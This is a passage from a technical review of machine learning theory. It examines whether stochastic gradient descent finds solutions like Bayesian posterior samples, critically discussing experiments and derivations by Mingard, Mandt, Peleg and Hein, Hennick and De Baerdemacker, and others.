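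They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and found that some functions appeared very often. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, P(r) = 1/(r ln N), where r is a function's rank and N is the number of functions. Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Ten billion draws can show only about ten of those orders directly, so the rest is an extrapolation. All the frequent functions were simple as measured by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for strings made of repeated pieces.

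Their explanation comes from algorithmic information theory, which gives the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. The bound rules out complex functions with high probability. It doesn't prove that any simple function is common, and a network with no preference at all would also satisfy it, so the evidence for the preference comes from the counts. The preference also has a cost. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the same network on complex target functions, it generalised badly.

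A result from learning theory, the PAC-Bayes theorem, turns the prior over functions into a limit on test error. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all m examples in the training set S. For a learner that samples from the posterior, the expected test error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. For example, if random weights fit 10,000 examples with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and δ is 0.05, the error is at most 9.6%. The quantity ln(1/P(S)) is the free energy of the previous section, for the 0-or-1 likelihood. Valle Pérez and colleagues computed such limits for image-recognition networks and found that they followed the real errors of trained networks fairly closely. To apply a theorem about posterior sampling to trained networks, however, they had to assume that SGD samples the weights with zero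 training error almost uniformly.

### Two probabilities for each function

Mingard and colleagues tested a version of that assumption with the comparison over functions described in the first section. They write P_B(f|S) for the posterior probability of f, and P_SGD(f|S) for the probability that training ends at f:

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫ P₀(w₀) · Pr(training on S from w₀ ends at weights that compute f) dw₀

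P_B depends on how many initial weights already compute f, and P_SGD on how many lead to f after training.

One task was to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST as even or odd. Mingard and colleagues usually trained on 10,000 images and distinguished functions by their labels on 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions that fit the training data. Counting trained networks gives P_SGD, but this method cannot work for P_B, because random weights would almost never label all 10,000 training images correctly.

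Mingard and colleagues instead used the theory of very wide networks. If a layer has many units with independent random weights, the output is a sum of many small independent contributions, so the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Such a distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process. Its covariance, the kernel K(x, x′), depends only on the architecture and the variances of the weights, and conditioning it on data requires only linear algebra. For squared loss, they treated the labels as targets of +1 and −1 with a noise variance of 0.002, sampled the outputs at the test images from the exact posterior, and kept only the signs. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, they required only the correct sign on each training image. That posterior can't be computed exactly, and the approximation they used tends to underestimate probabilities.

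The experiments covered fully connected networks on MNIST, convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST images of clothing, an LSTM (a network that reads sequences) on IMDb film reviews, and a fully connected network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. They used plain SGD as well as Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, which adjust the step size separately for each weight.

### How close the match is

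The cleanest comparison used a fully connected network on MNIST with squared loss, and took a million samples each from the posterior and from networks trained with SGD. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 99.96% of the posterior draws and 97.70% of the trained networks. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each distribution. A frequent function's probability under SGD typically differed from its posterior probability by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD.

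A factor of ten is small compared with the range of probabilities across the whole function space, where the average function that fits the data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, but it is large for predicting which of the frequent functions the next training run will find.

The number of matching functions also makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that a few hard test images cause most of the errors, and that errors on different images are nearly independent, both in the posterior and after SGD. The probability of a whole function is then roughly the product of the probabilities for each image. Ten hard images can produce 1,024 patterns of errors. The agreement over 913 functions therefore largely reflects similar error rates on each of a few images, and two rather different learning methods could both tend to misclassify the same images.

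The overlap was less complete in other cases. The table shows the share of each distribution that falls on functions found in both samples in Mingard and colleagues' squared-loss experiments.

| Task and optimiser | Share of posterior samples | Share of trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| IMDb reviews, Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% |
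| MNIST with 20% of labels randomised, SGD | 99.3% | 24.3% |

The IMDb figures come from only 2,200 trained networks, so many of the missing functions may just be rare. The bottom row is harder to dismiss because, with a fifth of the training labels randomised, three-quarters of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared among the posterior samples. SGD's average error was also 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior.

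An argument from Mingard and colleagues explains this failure. If the posterior probabilities of functions differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, SGD could distort each one by a factor of a thousand and still nearly always find the most probable functions. If the probabilities are closer together, the same distortion changes the outcome. Random labels make the posterior less concentrated, so the agreement should weaken, as it did. It also weakened with less data. With only 1,000 training images, about 40% of the networks trained with Adagrad computed functions that appeared in the posterior sample. The match therefore seems to depend on a strongly concentrated posterior and may not hold for noisy or scarce data.

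The posterior did predict one effect of changing the architecture. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) to a convolutional network, the lowest-error function they had found became more probable both in the posterior and after training with Adam.

The posterior cannot predict the effects of the optimiser, since it is the same whichever optimiser one uses. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, Adam's average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. With batches of 128, the error was 1.02% for RMSprop and 2.63% for Adagrad. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, and they are small next to the 50% error of random guessing. That description is fair when explaining why networks generalise at all. But the choice of optimiser more than doubled the number of mistakes, so the posterior is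 a much weaker guide to differences among networks that all perform well.

Mingard and colleagues also ran one experiment without the Gaussian process approximation. They returned to the small network with seven binary inputs, drew ten billion random settings of the weights, and kept those that gave the right output on 32 chosen inputs. The settings they kept are exact posterior samples. The probabilities of functions under SGD were again similar in size to those under the posterior, although with cross-entropy loss SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as they appeared in the posterior samples. The agreement is therefore not an artefact of the approximation, at least for a network with fewer than 100 hidden units.

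### What the theory of infinite width predicts

For very wide networks one can work out whether training produces posterior samples. With squared loss and a suitable scaling of the weights, each weight in such a network moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Let X be the training inputs, y their targets and f₀ the random function that the network computes before training. Gradient descent run to convergence then gives

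f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Θ is the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, it is the inner product of the output's gradients at those inputs with respect to the trained weights, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at the other. By the pathwise rule described earlier for linear models, a noiseless posterior sample has the same formula with K in place of Θ.

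If only the last layer is trained, the model is linear in its trainable weights and the neural tangent kernel Θ is proportional to the prior kernel K. The constant cancels, so training turns each random initial function into an exact posterior sample. If all the layers are trained, the earlier layers add further terms to Θ, which is then no longer proportional to K, and the trained functions still form a Gaussian process but not the posterior one.

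A network with one wide hidden layer of ReLU units shows the size of the difference. It has no biases, all its weights start with variance 1, and its output is scaled so that K(x, x) = 1 for inputs of length 1. We train it to output y for one such input and look at its prediction for another, 60 degrees away. Between the two inputs, K is 0.61 and Θ is 0.94, while Θ between each input and itself is 2. Training only the output layer gives predictions with mean 0.61y and variance 0.63, which match the posterior, whereas training both layers gives mean 0.47y and variance 0.65.

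The posterior for a prior with kernel Θ has the same mean as the second result, 0.47y, but a larger variance, 1.56. To close this gap, He et al. propose adding to each network a random function that stays fixed during training and makes the covariance of the initial functions equal to Θ. Training all the layers then yields exact samples from the posterior with kernel Θ. Ordinary training lacks this added function, so its runs vary less than samples from that posterior.

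Mingard and colleagues say that the linear approximation can be used to prove that gradient descent samples from the posterior in this regime. This is true when only the last layer is trained, but the claim is too strong when all layers are. Their own measurements on MNIST show a difference. The functions they found by sampling from the infinite-width theory of gradient descent accounted for 77.5% of the posterior but only 65.8% of the networks trained with SGD. This sampling missed many functions that were fairly probable under both the posterior and SGD. They suspected that the theory's assumption of infinitely small steps was the cause, but had not confirmed this. Real SGD thus agreed with the posterior better than the idealised theory did, so the theory cannot explain that agreement.

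### Drawing weights until they fit

A more direct test is to draw random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly, then measure its accuracy on new ones. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, call this procedure guess-and-check. It uses no gradients and produces exact samples from the posterior for the 0-or-1 likelihood, at any width. They used it to test the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well fill far more of weight space than solutions that do not, so nearly any search will find a good one. To illustrate that bad solutions exist, they trained a small network with a loss that rewarded it for misclassifying five test examples, and it still fitted all 11 of its training examples.

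Guess-and-check takes so many attempts that it is practical only for very small training sets. A random guess at the labels of 32 examples is right about once in four billion attempts, although random networks do better than that on simple tasks. Chiang and colleagues found that, on very small training sets, guess-and-check and a gradient-free search method both reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not needed to explain generalisation.

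Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the agreement to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. These unusually large weights produce large outputs, so once the network labels every training image correctly, the loss is already near zero, the gradients are tiny and training nearly stops. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check did no better than before.

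Multiplying all the weights in one layer of this ReLU network by a positive number rescales the output without changing any predicted label. The prior over classifications therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the initial weights, and neither does the posterior. SGD's results depended heavily on that scale, which is strong evidence against a close match in that setting.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, with up to 32 training examples from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They reasoned that an effect shared by SGD and guess-and-check must come from the architecture, and that an effect on SGD alone must come from the optimiser. Making the networks wider improved SGD but left guess-and-check almost unchanged, and random weights fitted the data just as often. Making them deeper lowered the accuracy of guess-and-check and made random weights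 fit the data less often, while SGD either got worse or stayed level. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but add that depth may well help when there is more data.

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, the gap between SGD and random sampling grew as networks widened. This is awkward for the posterior view, because engineers often widen networks to improve them. It also bears on Mingard and colleagues' method, which uses an infinitely wide network to approximate the posterior. However, Peleg and Hein used only 16 examples, and Mingard and colleagues had found that SGD matches the posterior more closely with more data. Guess-and-check cannot show whether the gap would close at 10,000 examples. The question was still unsettled in 2026, when Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, described the experimental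 results on it as seemingly contradictory.

### Why random solutions can generalise

For larger data sets, the evidence about random solutions comes from proofs. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved that random solutions generalise if the weights take only a fixed set of values and a small network computes the true function. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights.

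The main step in the argument is to compare how much of weight space good and bad solutions occupy. Suppose the learner's network has W units in each of D layers, each weight takes one of q values, and a network only w units wide computes the true function. A network that errs on more than a fraction t of inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−tn), so few bad networks fit a large training set. Many settings of the weights compute the true function, because there are many ways to place a copy of the small network inside the large one. The w units in each layer that form the copy need particular incoming weights, including zeros on the connections from spare units, and every other weight is free. A copy therefore fixes about wWD weights, and copies make up at least q^(−wWD) of all settings. Good solutions outnumber bad ones that fit the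 data once tn is larger than wWD ln q.

For example, if W is 1,000, D is 10 and w is 10, the copy fixes about 100,000 of some 10 million weights. The number of examples needed is proportional to the number of fixed weights. With 16 possible values per weight, this version of the argument still requires about 28 million examples to guarantee an error of 1%.

With continuous weights, exact copies have zero volume. Madhow and Wang show that the small network computes nearly the same function when its weights change slightly, so approximate copies have positive volume. Their bound on the error is proportional to wdWD/n, up to logarithms, where d is the depth of the small network. They also allow some training labels to be wrong, though the random network must still reproduce them. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is of order Wε, so for a network 1,000 units wide it is informative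 only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

These bounds are probably very pessimistic, because they grow in proportion to the width, while Peleg and Hein saw no harm from width in random networks. The bounds still show that a network can generalise without help from the optimiser. The theorems concern weights drawn uniformly from those that fit the training data, so they don't explain how SGD selects among these solutions.

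### Training past zero error

Mingard and colleagues mostly compared the posterior with the first solution that SGD reached, and their preferred explanation also concerns which solutions are found first. In models of evolution, a population tends to find the structures that the largest number of genotypes produce because it encounters them first, even if the process never reaches a steady state. They considered this a better analogy for most of their experiments than Langevin dynamics, which may take impractically long to reach its stationary distribution.

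Some runs continued for 64 epochs after training error reached zero. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss and a batch size of 128, this lowered Adam's average test error from 2.20% to 1.73% and Adagrad's from 2.63% to 2.19%, but RMSprop's hardly changed. The probabilities of individual functions also moved closer to the posterior on average, though changing the optimiser made more difference than training for longer.

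Peleg and Hein found that longer training had the opposite effect. After one epoch, SGD's networks had margins (a measure of how far an input lies from the boundary between classes) similar to those of random networks that fit the data. With further training, the margins grew and accuracy rose well above that of guess-and-check. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, which are exact posterior samples and already classified every training example correctly. Training improved nearly all of them, and they ended up with about the same margins and accuracy as ordinarily trained networks, so they did not remain posterior samples.

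The likelihood may explain part of the conflict. Guess-and-check accepts any network that labels the training data correctly, even by a tiny margin, while cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, even after every label is correct. Mingard and colleagues' posterior for squared loss also requires more than correct signs, because a noise variance of 0.002 keeps the outputs on the training images close to +1 or −1. The likelihood cannot be the whole explanation, since their cross-entropy comparison required only correct signs and the match still improved with longer training. The experiments also differ greatly in the amount of data.

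Sixty-four epochs at this batch size are only about 5,000 steps. Mingard and colleagues suggested that the extra epochs might bring the optimiser closer to its steady state, but a smaller gap from the posterior is not enough to show that the endpoints no longer depend on the initial weights.

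## The view that SGD settles into a tempered posterior

According to the equilibrium account, training ends in a balance near a minimum, where the gradient pulls the weights back as fast as the differences between batches push them away. For a regular model, one can calculate the resulting distribution and compare it with the posterior. The two usually have different shapes, and no choice of temperature removes the difference.

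### Fluctuations around a quadratic minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculate the stationary distribution of SGD with a constant learning rate. They assume that the loss near its minimum at w = 0 is a quadratic bowl, ½wᵀHw. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues, all positive, are the curvatures of the bowl in different directions. They also assume that the minibatch noise is Gaussian with covariance C/B, where B is the batch size and C is the covariance of single-example gradients, which is constant throughout the bowl. Finally, they assume that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.

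One can find the result by following the covariance of the weights, Σ, through a single step. The step multiplies the weights by I − ηH and adds noise, so the new covariance is

(I − ηH) Σ (I − ηH) + (η²/B) C

In a stationary distribution this must equal Σ. Expanding the product, dividing by η and dropping the one remaining term that is smaller by a factor of η leaves

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B) C

The weights therefore spread further when the learning rate is higher or the batches are smaller. The posterior for the same bowl is also a Gaussian centred at the minimum, with covariance H⁻¹/n, and whether it matches the distribution of the weights depends on C.

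If the noise is equally strong in every direction, so that C = cI, the solution is Σ = (ηc/2B)H⁻¹. This is exactly a tempered posterior, with β = 2B/(ηcn). It is the Langevin case from the first section, and is why the equilibrium account is attractive.

SGD's noise is usually different. When the data come from the model itself and the loss is the negative log-probability, C and H are both equal to the Fisher information matrix at the true weights. Setting C = H gives

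Σ = (η/2B) I

SGD then fluctuates by the same amount in every direction, because steeper directions of the bowl pull the weights back harder but also have proportionally more noise, and the two effects cancel. The posterior, in contrast, is narrower in steeper directions.

Suppose a model has two weights and H = diag(1, 100), and SGD trains it on 10,000 examples with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 10. SGD's variance is 0.00005 in both directions. The posterior's variance is 0.0001 in the shallow direction and 0.000001 in the steep one, so SGD's is half as large in the first and 50 times as large in the second. Changing the temperature cannot fix this, because it multiplies both posterior variances by the same factor. Matching SGD would require β = 2 in the shallow direction and β = 0.02 in the steep one. Singularities do not cause the mismatch, since the model is regular and the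 loss is exactly quadratic.

### What it takes to sample the posterior

The mismatch disappears if the curvature is the same in all directions. Changing the algorithm can also remove it. Mandt and colleagues replace the single learning rate with a matrix, called a preconditioner, that multiplies each gradient. They prove that the preconditioner (2B/n)C⁻¹ makes the stationary distribution equal to the posterior. In the example, this gives learning rates of 0.002 in the shallow direction and 0.00002 in the steep one.

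If SGD must use one learning rate, they choose the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical. For d weights the best rate is

η = (2B/n) · d / tr(C)

where tr(C) is the sum of the diagonal entries of C. In the example this is about 0.00004. It gives a variance of about 0.000002 in both directions, which is twice the posterior's in the steep direction but only a fiftieth of it in the shallow one.

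Mandt and colleagues also measured the divergence on real data. They fitted linear regressions to ratings of 4,898 wines and to measurements of 45,730 proteins, and a logistic regression to 245,057 examples of skin and non-skin colours. The models had at most 11 input features. The table shows each method's KL divergence from the posterior, using the best learning rate or preconditioner for each version of SGD and the largest stable step for SGLD.

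| Sampler | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 1,000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, separate rate for each weight | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

The covariance of SGD's weights agreed closely with the equation above, so the theory describes SGD well in these models, but the distribution it describes can be far from the posterior. Giving each weight its own learning rate helped little, because the steep and shallow directions generally involve many weights. The full preconditioner worked but is impractical for a large network, since its number of entries is the square of the number of weights. The paper is best understood as showing how to turn SGD into an approximate sampler, and gives no reason to think ordinary training is already one.

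A second modification is to average the weights over time. If C = H and SGD has already reached its stationary distribution, the average over one pass through the data has approximately the posterior covariance. Averaging mostly cancels the fast fluctuations in steep directions but preserves the slower ones in shallow directions. In the example, the averages have variances of about 0.000037 and 0.000001. The variance in the steep direction now matches the posterior, but a single pass is too short for the shallow direction to match. A higher learning rate would bring the shallow direction closer, up to the point where the steps become unstable in the steep direction. Mandt and colleagues conclude that the method requires a data set that is large compared with the ratio between the highest and lowest curvatures. That ratio is very large in neural networks, where many curvatures are close to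 zero.

These conclusions depend on how closely the noise follows the curvature. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) tested a related assumption in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The noise covariance was nearly proportional to the Fisher matrix in every configuration, though the constant of proportionality was not the η/B assumed in their theory. They estimated only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so the test provides little evidence about directions that mix many weights.

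Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless give the stationary density as proportional to exp(−BL/η), where L is the loss. Near a quadratic minimum, plain SGD has that density only if its noise is equally strong in every direction. Noise proportional to the Fisher matrix is equally strong in every direction only if all the curvatures are equal. Their theorem also requires a positive definite Fisher matrix, which excludes singular models.

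### Directions that keep their initial spread

The stationary covariance describes a run that has already forgotten its start. The same model shows how long forgetting takes. If C = H and the starting weights have variance σ₀², the variance over many runs after t steps, along a direction with curvature h, is

σ₀² e^(−2ηht) + (η/2B)(1 − e^(−2ηht))

The first term is what remains of the initial spread, and the second is the spread due to minibatch noise. A Bayesian who uses the starting distribution as a prior gets a posterior variance of 1/(σ₀⁻² + nh). The next table uses the same learning rate, batch size and data as before, with σ₀² = 1 and some shallower directions added. One epoch is a thousand steps.

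| Curvature h | SGD, 10,000 steps | SGD, 1,000,000 steps | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00005 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SGD has reached equilibrium in the two steepest directions, but its distribution there has the wrong shape. In the exactly flat direction, it agrees with the posterior because neither the data nor the noise changes the initial spread, as in the w₁ + w₂ model from the first section, and not because SGD has reached equilibrium.

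SGD matches the posterior worst in the weakly curved directions. At h = 0.01, its variance is about 80 times the posterior's after 10 epochs, equal to it at around 230, and about 1/200 of it after 1,000. Training for longer therefore does not bring the weights steadily closer to the posterior, and the variances match at different times in different directions. A network can have some directions where SGD's variance is too large, some where it is about right, and some where it is too small, all at once, so a single temperature may not describe the whole distribution at any point in training.

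The equilibrium is also local. Mandt and colleagues note that the time a noisy process takes to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. SGD can therefore reach equilibrium within one minimum while its starting weights still determine which minimum it is in.

### Noise scale and batch size

In the stationary covariance, the learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio η/B. (Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, rescales the covariance but leaves its shape unchanged.) Smith and Le arrived at the same ratio by treating SGD as a stochastic differential equation. They define the noise scale

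g = η(n/B − 1) ≈ ηn/B

which is about 1 in the example above. Their argument is that the gradient drives the weights towards deep minima and noise drives them towards broad ones. Since Bayesian evidence rewards both depth and breadth, test accuracy should be best at an intermediate amount of noise.

They tested this with a network of 800 hidden ReLU units trained on 1,000 MNIST images. At a fixed learning rate, test accuracy after 10,000 steps was highest at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. When they varied the size of the training set, the best batch size also rose in proportion to it above about 20,000 images.

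This is good evidence that noise affects which solutions SGD finds and that the noise scale is the right measure of its strength. It is much weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because the same scaling follows from any theory that treats SGD as a gradient plus noise of this size. The network also had no penalty on large weights, so the loss contained no Gaussian prior from which to calculate the Bayesian evidence. When Smith and Le added such a penalty, the difference in accuracy between small and large batches shrank significantly. They did not compare SGD's weights with samples from a posterior, a comparison the equilibrium account needs.

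### Slow diffusion in a singular model

The derivation by Mandt and colleagues fails if the loss has zero curvature in any direction, because nothing pulls the weights back along that direction and there is no equilibrium to calculate. In practice, the behavior depends on the minibatch noise near degenerate points. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2026), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, prove that for small learning rates the structure of the noise affects how the weights drift along a set of solutions.

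Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to extend the equilibrium result to singular models, starting from how far the weights travel during training. In ordinary Brownian motion, the distance from the start, R, grows like the square root of time, t^(1/2). In their experiments, R often grows faster than this early in training and more slowly later. They compare the late phase to water seeping through soil, where narrow channels and dead ends slow the flow. The low-loss regions of weight space correspond to the pores of the soil.

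Their theory describes this motion with three exponents. The first is the local learning coefficient λ, which they interpret as the fractal dimension of the pores. The second is the spectral dimension d_s, which says how quickly the motion reaches new territory: the volume visited by time t grows like t^(d_s/2). The third is the walk dimension, which determines the distance travelled through R ∝ t^(1/d_walk). A relation from the physics of porous materials connects them:

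d_walk = 2λ/d_s

A walk dimension of 2 is ordinary Brownian motion, and a larger value means slower movement. They then calculate an effective diffusion coefficient, which measures how strongly noise spreads the weights. Diffusion coefficients have units of length squared over time, and crossing a distance ξ takes a time proportional to ξ^(d_walk), so

D_ξ = ξ² / ξ^(d_walk) = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

The length ξ is the scale at which one averages over the fine details of the landscape.

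The last step is to find the steady state. Slow diffusion changes the equation for how probability spreads over time, replacing the usual time derivative with a fractional one that depends on the whole history of the motion. In a steady state nothing changes, so both derivatives are zero and the answer is the familiar one. In a region where D_ξ is roughly constant, and with their friction constant set to 1, the density is

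p(w) ∝ exp(−Lₙ(w)/D_ξ)

This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and β = 1/(nD_ξ). Regions with different λ have different temperatures, so the theory allows some solutions to be harder for SGD to reach than others.

The formula for the walk dimension depends on an analogy that fails in simple cases. In a porous material, the fractal dimension measures how the volume of the pores grows with distance, whereas the learning coefficient measures how the volume of good weights shrinks as the tolerated loss falls. Suppose a model has two weights, the loss w₁², and noise of equal strength in both directions. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2. The weights diffuse freely along the flat direction w₂, so both the distance and the volume visited grow like t^(1/2), which makes d_s equal to 1. The formula then gives a walk dimension of 2 × ½ / 1 = 1, and therefore a distance proportional to t, but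 the true walk dimension is 2. The example also violates the theory's bound, presented with a proof, that d_s cannot exceed λ at long times.

A more serious problem is that the steady state requires noise of equal strength in every direction. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start with noise proportional to the Hessian, as in the case C = H, and argue that a single number can approximate it when the learning rate is small or the batches are large. Their proof shows that the error becomes small in absolute terms, but only because the noise itself vanishes. In the two-weight example, the noise strengths stay in the ratio 1 to 100 however small the learning rate is, and Σ depends on these relative strengths. The new theory is supposed to cover regular models as well as singular ones, but for a regular minimum with C = H it predicts a covariance proportional to H⁻¹, while the exact calculation gives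 one proportional to I.

The scale ξ also has more influence than a choice of resolution should. A larger λ lowers the diffusion coefficient when ξ is above 1 and raises it when ξ is below 1. With d_s = 1, for example, moving from λ = 1 to λ = 2 changes D_ξ from 1 to 1/4 if ξ = 2, and from 1 to 4 if ξ = ½. Whether degenerate regions are hotter or colder than others thus depends on whether ξ is above or below 1. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say when discussing the formula that a small λ means faster diffusion, but they test the steady state with ξ = 0.5, where the formula implies slower diffusion.

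### How far the weights travel

To test the diffusion theory, Hennick and De Baerdemacker recorded the distance R travelled by the weights of several networks over training time t. Some were language models already trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and they trained these for another 1,000 steps on the same data. The others were image classifiers, which they adapted to a new set of images, first with Adam and then with 2,000 steps of SGD. They estimated λ separately and fitted a straight line to log R against log t. The slope of this line is the exponent in R ∝ t^slope.

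| Model | λ | d_s | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 (images) | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 |

The lines fitted well, with r² (the share of the variation that the line explains) of about 0.98 for the language models and nearly 1 for ResNet18, so the distance closely follows a power law over these runs. But the exponents vary a good deal. Ten times as many steps would roughly double the distance for the smallest language model, while the largest is close to ordinary Brownian motion. ResNet18 would move less than 1% further, so it was barely moving during the SGD phase.

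These fits do not test the relation between the three exponents, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker did not measure the spectral dimension d_s separately. They calculated it by multiplying the fitted slope by 2λ, so d_walk = 2λ/d_s holds whatever λ is. Their check that d_s is no larger than λ is likewise equivalent to checking that the slope is no larger than ½. A real test would use a separate measurement of the volume that SGD visits and check whether the three exponents satisfy the relation.

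A power law does not require a porous landscape either. In the quadratic model, steep directions stop adding to the distance once they reach equilibrium, while shallower ones keep spreading. If the curvatures cover a wide enough range, the total distance can grow as a power of time with an exponent below ½.

The estimates of d_s were also unstable. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 50 identical networks on MNIST from different random weights. The learning coefficients were similar, between about 18 and 24, but d_s ranged from −0.33 to 15.5. A dimension can't be negative, and they attribute the negative value to the early part of training, when estimates of λ can be negative. The spread among the positive values is also a problem for the theory. With ξ = 0.5, the diffusion coefficient D_ξ is about 2 for a run with d_s = 15.5 and about 28,000 for one with d_s = 2.4. Since D_ξ acts as a temperature,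 these two runs of the same network on the same data would belong to tempered posteriors with very different temperatures.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit their claim to plain SGD. With Adam, the distance the weights travelled on MNIST did not show the strong correlation with λ that they found for SGD. They suggest that Adam's separate step size for each weight changes the effective geometry of the weight space, and that its spectral dimension can change during training. Most large networks are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, so the theory would have to be extended to cover them.

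### The two-moons experiment

The direct evidence for a tempered posterior comes from a much smaller task. Hennick and De Baerdemacker generated a two-moons data set, 512 points in the shape of two interlocking crescents, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units to separate the crescents. They ran SGD from 500 random starts for 200 epochs each and discarded the runs that did not converge. They approximated the posterior with SGLD. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with the share of posterior samples.

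Before any correction, SGD had a larger share in one cluster than the posterior did. SGD's solutions also tended to have low learning coefficients. After Hennick and De Baerdemacker applied their tempering formula, the two sets of shares were almost identical, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because they chose ξ = 0.5 after comparing how well different values fitted the SGD solutions. The result shows only that some value of ξ makes the distributions agree on this data set. Matching shares is also fairly easy. With two clusters, for instance, raising both shares to an adjustable power and rescaling them can reproduce any other pair with the same ranking. The network has more than 4,000 weights, and comparing clusters ignores how the solutions vary within each one. A more convincing test would choose ξ on one data set and use it, unchanged, to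 predict the shares on another.

The approximate posterior also depends on SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest learning coefficients, because they expected the posterior to concentrate there. If SGLD did not move freely between clusters, its samples would partly reflect this choice, and any region that SGD had missed would probably be missing from the approximate posterior too. Even when SGLD mixes well, a constant step size generally makes its distribution wider than the true posterior, as Mandt and colleagues showed for the quadratic case.

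There is also little reason to think that SGD had reached a steady state. With batches of 128, 200 epochs are about 800 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the quadratic model implies that any direction with a curvature below about 0.06 would still have more than a third of its initial variance. The 500 runs began from different random weights, so the distribution over clusters could easily reflect where they started. Repeating the experiment with a different initialisation distribution, or continuing the same runs for much longer, would show whether each cluster's share of the runs is a property of equilibrium.

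Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume a steady state, but acknowledge that label noise could instead keep probability flowing between regions indefinitely. They also prove that unless something confines the weights, their equation has no stationary distribution when the distance travelled includes even a small part that grows in proportion to time.

They suggest that their theory explains the agreement Mingard and colleagues found. But most of the training runs in that study stopped as soon as the network fit the training data perfectly, and a theory of the steady state doesn't apply to runs that stop so early.

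## The view that the posterior maps the stages of training

Murfet, Chen, Lau, Hoogland and their collaborators claim roughly that SGD could pass through the same kinds of solution as the posterior, in a similar order, without sampling from the posterior or reaching a steady state. This claim is weaker than the two accounts considered so far. As data accumulate, the posterior moves between solutions, and they use these moves as a guide to which changes to expect during training. Their experiments compare sequences of solutions, which is the loosest of the three tests described in the first section.

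The main reason to expect a connection is that critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero, affect both processes. As n grows, the posterior concentrates around critical points with low free energy. Gradient descent slows down near critical points because the gradient is small there, so the loss plateaus. Chen and colleagues stress that the two processes can still move between critical points differently. The posterior can shift its probability to a distant region once that region has the lower free energy, whereas SGD has to travel through the weights in between.

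### Polygons in the posterior and in training

The clearest example is the toy model of superposition, the six-input network whose solutions include the pentagon and the hexagon. It outputs ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the six points in the plane. Chen and colleagues catalogue 18 families of critical points: the three in the earlier table and 15 kinds of square.

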